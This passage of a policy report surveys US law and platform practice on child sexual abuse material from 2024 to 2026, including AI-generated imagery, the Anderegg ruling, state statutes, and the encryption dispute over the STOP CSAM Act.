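The Tech Coalition acted first, opening Pathways in July 2024, a free collection of advice for companies outside the group that includes a guide to filing CyberTipline reports. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, counted Pathways as fulfilling a recommendation, but noted that most of the changes made since April were already under way before the Stanford report. NCMEC also published written guidelines for platforms that year. They cover online enticement and child sex trafficking, which platforms had just become legally required to report, so they only partly fill the gap in written advice.

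Platforms were slower to improve the reports themselves. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. At first, police could not act on over 90% of xAI's reports because the reports included so little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC raised the problem with xAI and then with X Corp. By January 10, 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more detail.

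More changes followed that year, after Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April. In August NCMEC told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the file and its web address. When a report concerns a generated image, xAI can include the prompt, which shows police what the user was trying to make. The committee credits the inquiry, but xAI's resubmission came three months before the inquiry began, and NCMEC had already seen better reports from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. NCMEC's own complaints, and perhaps the Bloomberg article, probably helped too.

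Provenance standards have made some progress. Amazon says its image models put an invisible watermark in every picture and by default attach a record of how it was made. This can help police recognize an image from an Amazon model, but not one from another company's tool that adds no such mark. Platforms were asked to tick "Generative AI" whenever they suspected it, but through 2025 they largely did not, as the gap between 11,000 and 158,000 labelled files shows.

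## Laws and bills from 2024 to 2026, and Perrino's position on them

In April 2024, Perrino and his eight co-authors asked Congress to give NCMEC more money, require platforms to keep reported files for at least 180 days, legally protect cloud companies that store CSAM for NCMEC, and set clear criminal penalties for AI-generated CSAM within constitutional limits. About two weeks later, President Biden signed the REPORT Act, which met two of these requests.

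| Request to Congress, April 2024 | REPORT Act, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| More money for NCMEC | None |
| Platforms keep reported files for at least 180 days | One year |
| Legal protection for NCMEC's cloud suppliers | Limited liability for companies that store CSAM under contract with NCMEC and meet security requirements |
| Penalties for AI-generated CSAM | None |

The Stanford researchers cannot take credit for this, because the Senate had passed the bill in December 2023. But the longer retention period helps with the backlog they described. A Task Force detective who reaches a report after four months can now get the platform's records. The act also gave platforms even more reason to report everything by raising the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest platforms and $600,000 for the rest.

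### What the Constitution allows

The authors qualified their request for criminal penalties because the First Amendment protects some AI-generated images. Whether someone can go to prison over an AI-generated image depends on whether it shows a real child, whether it is obscene and, since a ruling in August 2026, whether the person only kept it at home.

According to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memo for state lawmakers, appeals courts have consistently treated sexually explicit pictures made by using AI to alter photographs of real children as child pornography under federal law. The Supreme Court has said that altered images affect the interests of real children but left open whether the ban on them is constitutional. Since May 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people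 without their consent, including AI fakes. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

The law is different for equally realistic images of children who do not exist. Congress banned such images in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had denied CSAM First Amendment protection mainly because making it involves abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. Neither reason applies when there is no child. The government offered four other reasons: offenders could use virtual images to groom children, the images might encourage abuse, they might sustain the market for real CSAM, and they would make it harder to prove that a photograph was real. The Court rejected all four. On the last, it said the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

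Congress passed a new ban in 2003, limited to images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. A defendant can generally avoid conviction by proving that no real minor was used to make the image. A separate statute, Section 1466A, bans obscene images of minors whether or not the minor exists. An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

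*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) concluded that an AI image may be criminal if it shows an identifiable child, if it is obscene, or if the model's training data included real abuse images. Otherwise, existing precedent protects it. A jury would probably find most realistic pictures of child rape obscene, so the 2002 ruling protects fewer AI images than it may seem to.

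### The Anderegg ruling

Making or distributing an obscene AI image of a child is a federal crime, but keeping one at home may not be. On August 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* that the First Amendment protected Anderegg from prosecution solely for keeping such images at home.

The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children. The user had explained to the minor how he made them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors say he generated hundreds of images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor.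 The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

The Seventh Circuit relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend that protection to CSAM because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures. Prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real child, so *Osborne* did not apply. They argued that his computer had crossed state lines, but the trial judge had pointed out that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly had too.

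The government also made the Stanford paper's point about searches for children who do not exist. The panel answered that the Supreme Court had rejected essentially the same argument in 2002, and that an appeals court could not overrule that decision. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about this.

The decision is narrow. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and Seventh Circuit rulings bind federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In January 2026 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss a similar possession charge against a man named Yener. Investigators had found his AI images outside his home, in a storage unit and on a phone he was carrying in a diner. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an overview from the National Association of Attorneys General, concludes from this ruling that *Stanley* protects the home and not private possession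 in general.

In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a jury had convicted Seaton of receiving obscene anime images of children. The Eighth Circuit held that obscene images are unprotected whether the children in them are real or fictional. This is stricter than the Anderegg ruling but does not directly contradict it, because receiving an image is a different offence from keeping it. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

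Judge Lee, who wrote the Anderegg opinion, added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance, and one of the other two judges joined it. He noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If AI models need real abuse images, he reasoned, demand for virtual images could increase demand for real ones, the kind of harm that justified the ban in *Osborne*. The prosecutors had not made this argument. Lee also cited the July 2025 New York Times article, but only on how realistic AI images had become, not for its inflated report count. In a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

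### State laws

By July 2026 at least thirty states had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI-generated material expressly, according to NAAG. The count may leave out states whose older, broader laws already cover this material.

State laws differ on whether the image must depict a real child. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a survey of AI legislation, contrasts Arizona and Texas. Arizona's HB 2678 makes an AI-generated explicit image a crime when it depicts an actual minor. Texas's SB 20, in force since September 2025, applies whether or not the minor exists. Arizona's law requires prosecutors to connect the image to a real child, which investigators often cannot do. Texas's law has no such requirement, but it is more open to constitutional challenge.

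WashU Law sees a possible conflict between laws like Texas's SB 20 and the 2002 Supreme Court decision. SB 20 partly avoids this conflict by covering only obscene images, as the federal obscenity statute does. The reasoning in the Anderegg case is a more immediate threat to SB 20, because the law also punishes possession. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) raised the possibility of a challenge on those grounds, though Texas courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit.

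Other states define the offence by how the image looks. Alabama and Arkansas require it to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, while California requires only that it appear to show a person under 18. Texas and Wyoming also regulate AI development. Texas made it a felony to use a child's image with the intent to train AI to produce CSAM, and Wyoming bans developing AI systems designed for that purpose.

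### The ENFORCE Act

The federal bill closest to the Stanford authors' fourth request is the ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously on December 16, 2025. It would mainly give convictions under the obscenity statute the same consequences as convictions for child pornography. Offenders would have to register as sex offenders and be supervised after prison, courts would presume that defendants should stay in jail before trial, and prosecutors could bring charges however long ago the offence took place. The bill would not create a general ban on realistic AI images.

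The bill would also update the definition of "modified" CSAM, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025). NCMEC supports the bill. Because it builds on obscenity law, it mostly stays within the limit set in 2002. But it could not make Anderegg's possession charge constitutional, because tougher consequences do not change what the First Amendment protects.

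The House received the bill the next day and had taken no action on it by August 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists it as "Held at the desk", which means the House had not sent it to a committee. It will expire if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The 2024 request for penalties came from all nine Stanford authors and predates the bill, so it does not show that Perrino supports the ENFORCE Act.

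A House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would go further by removing the defence that no real minor was used. Courts would probably be more sceptical of it, because it would bring federal law closer to the 1996 ban. The bill had not left committee by July 2026.

None of these measures gives AI companies legal protection for testing whether their models will produce CSAM. Federal law has no research exception, so a tester who generates an illegal image may have committed a crime. NAAG suggests an exception similar to the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers for hacking.

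### The 2025 letter against the STOP CSAM Act

On June 11, 2025, Perrino took a public position on the STOP CSAM Act, which he had mentioned only in passing in 2023. He and Ryan Polk, the Internet Society's director of internet policy, signed the organization's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *STOP CSAM Act Threatens Everyone’s Online Safety and Security* (2025). They wrote on behalf of the Internet Society and did not discuss AI or the CyberTipline.

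They objected mainly to Section 5, which they wanted the committee to remove or significantly revise. Victims can already sue offenders for damages. Section 5 would also let them sue providers of internet services or software, whether companies, nonprofits or individuals, for "recklessly" facilitating or promoting exploitation.

In law, a person is usually reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and disregards it. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted messaging app can expect that some of its users exchange CSAM, but it cannot see which ones. A victim's lawyer could argue that the operator was reckless to offer encryption anyway. If the law required knowledge of the particular material, the case would be much harder to make. Perrino and Polk feared that companies would weaken their encryption to avoid such lawsuits, exposing everyone's messages, medical records and bank details to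 criminals.

They made a similar argument about infrastructure. A content delivery network, for example, keeps copies of other companies' files on servers around the world so that websites load faster. It usually cannot tell what is in encrypted traffic, but under Section 5 a victim might still sue it. The letter warned that such businesses could refuse to carry encrypted traffic, or shut down. The cost of defending a lawsuit could ruin a small operator, but a general refusal to carry encrypted traffic seems unlikely because, as Perrino and Polk noted, most internet traffic is encrypted.

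The letter also presents encryption as a protection for children. In its example, a 12-year-old named Kevin messages his friends on an encrypted app, and his parents can block requests from strangers. Encryption would keep his photos from hackers and from the company. It would not stop an offender who is already talking to him from asking for pictures, and in the example much of the protection from such offenders comes from the parents' block. Perrino and Polk did not address the loss of evidence when encryption prevents CyberTipline reports, some of which could have led police to abused children.

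Perrino's preferred alternatives to new liability are clearer in a podcast interview from February 2025, in which he favoured platform transparency, more research, and safety tools shared between companies. When the conversation turned to CSAM, he talked about other matters and took no position on AI-generated CSAM.

### The sponsors' reply and the encryption defence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, lead the bill. At a hearing in March 2025, Durbin replied to privacy critics that the bill would increase privacy for victims, because courts would keep images of their abuse under seal even after they reach adulthood. Hawley argued that only the threat of lawsuits would change how large platforms behave, since in his view Facebook had not changed its conduct after paying a $5 billion privacy settlement in 2019. Privacy Daily's *Durbin Claims CSAM Bill Bolsters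 Privacy, Despite Encryption Concerns* reported both replies and noted that NCMEC testified in favour of the bill. Sealing the records would benefit victims, but it has nothing to do with encryption.

Under the 2025 version of the bill, encryption could not be an "independent basis" for holding a company liable, and a company could defend itself against some claims by showing that encryption made it "technologically impossible" to comply. Perrino and Polk did not discuss either protection.

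The Center for Democracy & Technology signed a letter with 21 other groups on the same day. The letter argued that a court could still count encryption against a company if there was some other evidence, which there always would be (CDT, 2025). The impossibility defence covered only certain offences, and a company could use it only after being sued. The groups asked Congress to require knowledge of each instance of CSAM, and generally to bar courts from treating encryption as evidence of that knowledge. They also complained that the sponsors had brought back a recklessness standard. This helps explain why Perrino and Polk wrote that their concerns had grown since the previous Congress, despite "some progress" then.

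The bill's protections make it unlikely that a company would lose a case just for offering encryption, but they do much less to protect it from the cost of defending itself. Companies may change their products to avoid that cost. It is uncertain how many would, and neither letter includes evidence on this.

### The AI-labelling rule

Pfefferkorn agreed with the encryption critics, but in August 2025 she raised a separate objection in Techdirt. The bill would require platforms to state in each CyberTipline report whether a file was made or altered with AI, software or "any other computer-generated or technological means", if that information was reasonably available. A platform that knowingly left it out or gave false information could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000.

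She and Grossman had urged platforms to label AI images more consistently. But under the bill's wording, a photograph of real abuse that someone had only brightened or flipped would need the same label as a picture of an imaginary child. An officer could not use that label to decide which report to investigate first. The confusion over Amazon's reports supports her objection, since it also came from a single box with several meanings.

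Pfefferkorn also thought the penalties would make platforms more cautious without making them more accurate. Platforms might label anything doubtful as AI and add a disclaimer, while moderators would have to spend longer studying extremely disturbing images. One platform employee told her that even with significant effort, it was very hard to tell whether an AI image was based on a real child. The word "knowingly" should protect a moderator who makes an honest mistake, but she noted that a platform could still face a costly investigation before the government cleared it.

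### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the STOP CSAM Act in 2025, but the full Senate did not vote on it separately. In July 2026 Hawley announced that he had attached it to the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. It is part of a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the committee in charge. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress in November to pass the defence bill partly because it would protect children. Durbin and Hawley have also introduced a bill to stop platforms from forcing such cases into private arbitration.

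The amendment keeps the standard that Perrino and Polk opposed. Victims could sue a company that recklessly promotes or aids child exploitation, or recklessly hosts, stores or makes available CSAM, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. The House version of the defence bill does not contain this part. Negotiators had not published a final text by December 5, 2026. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) expected Congress to vote the following week.
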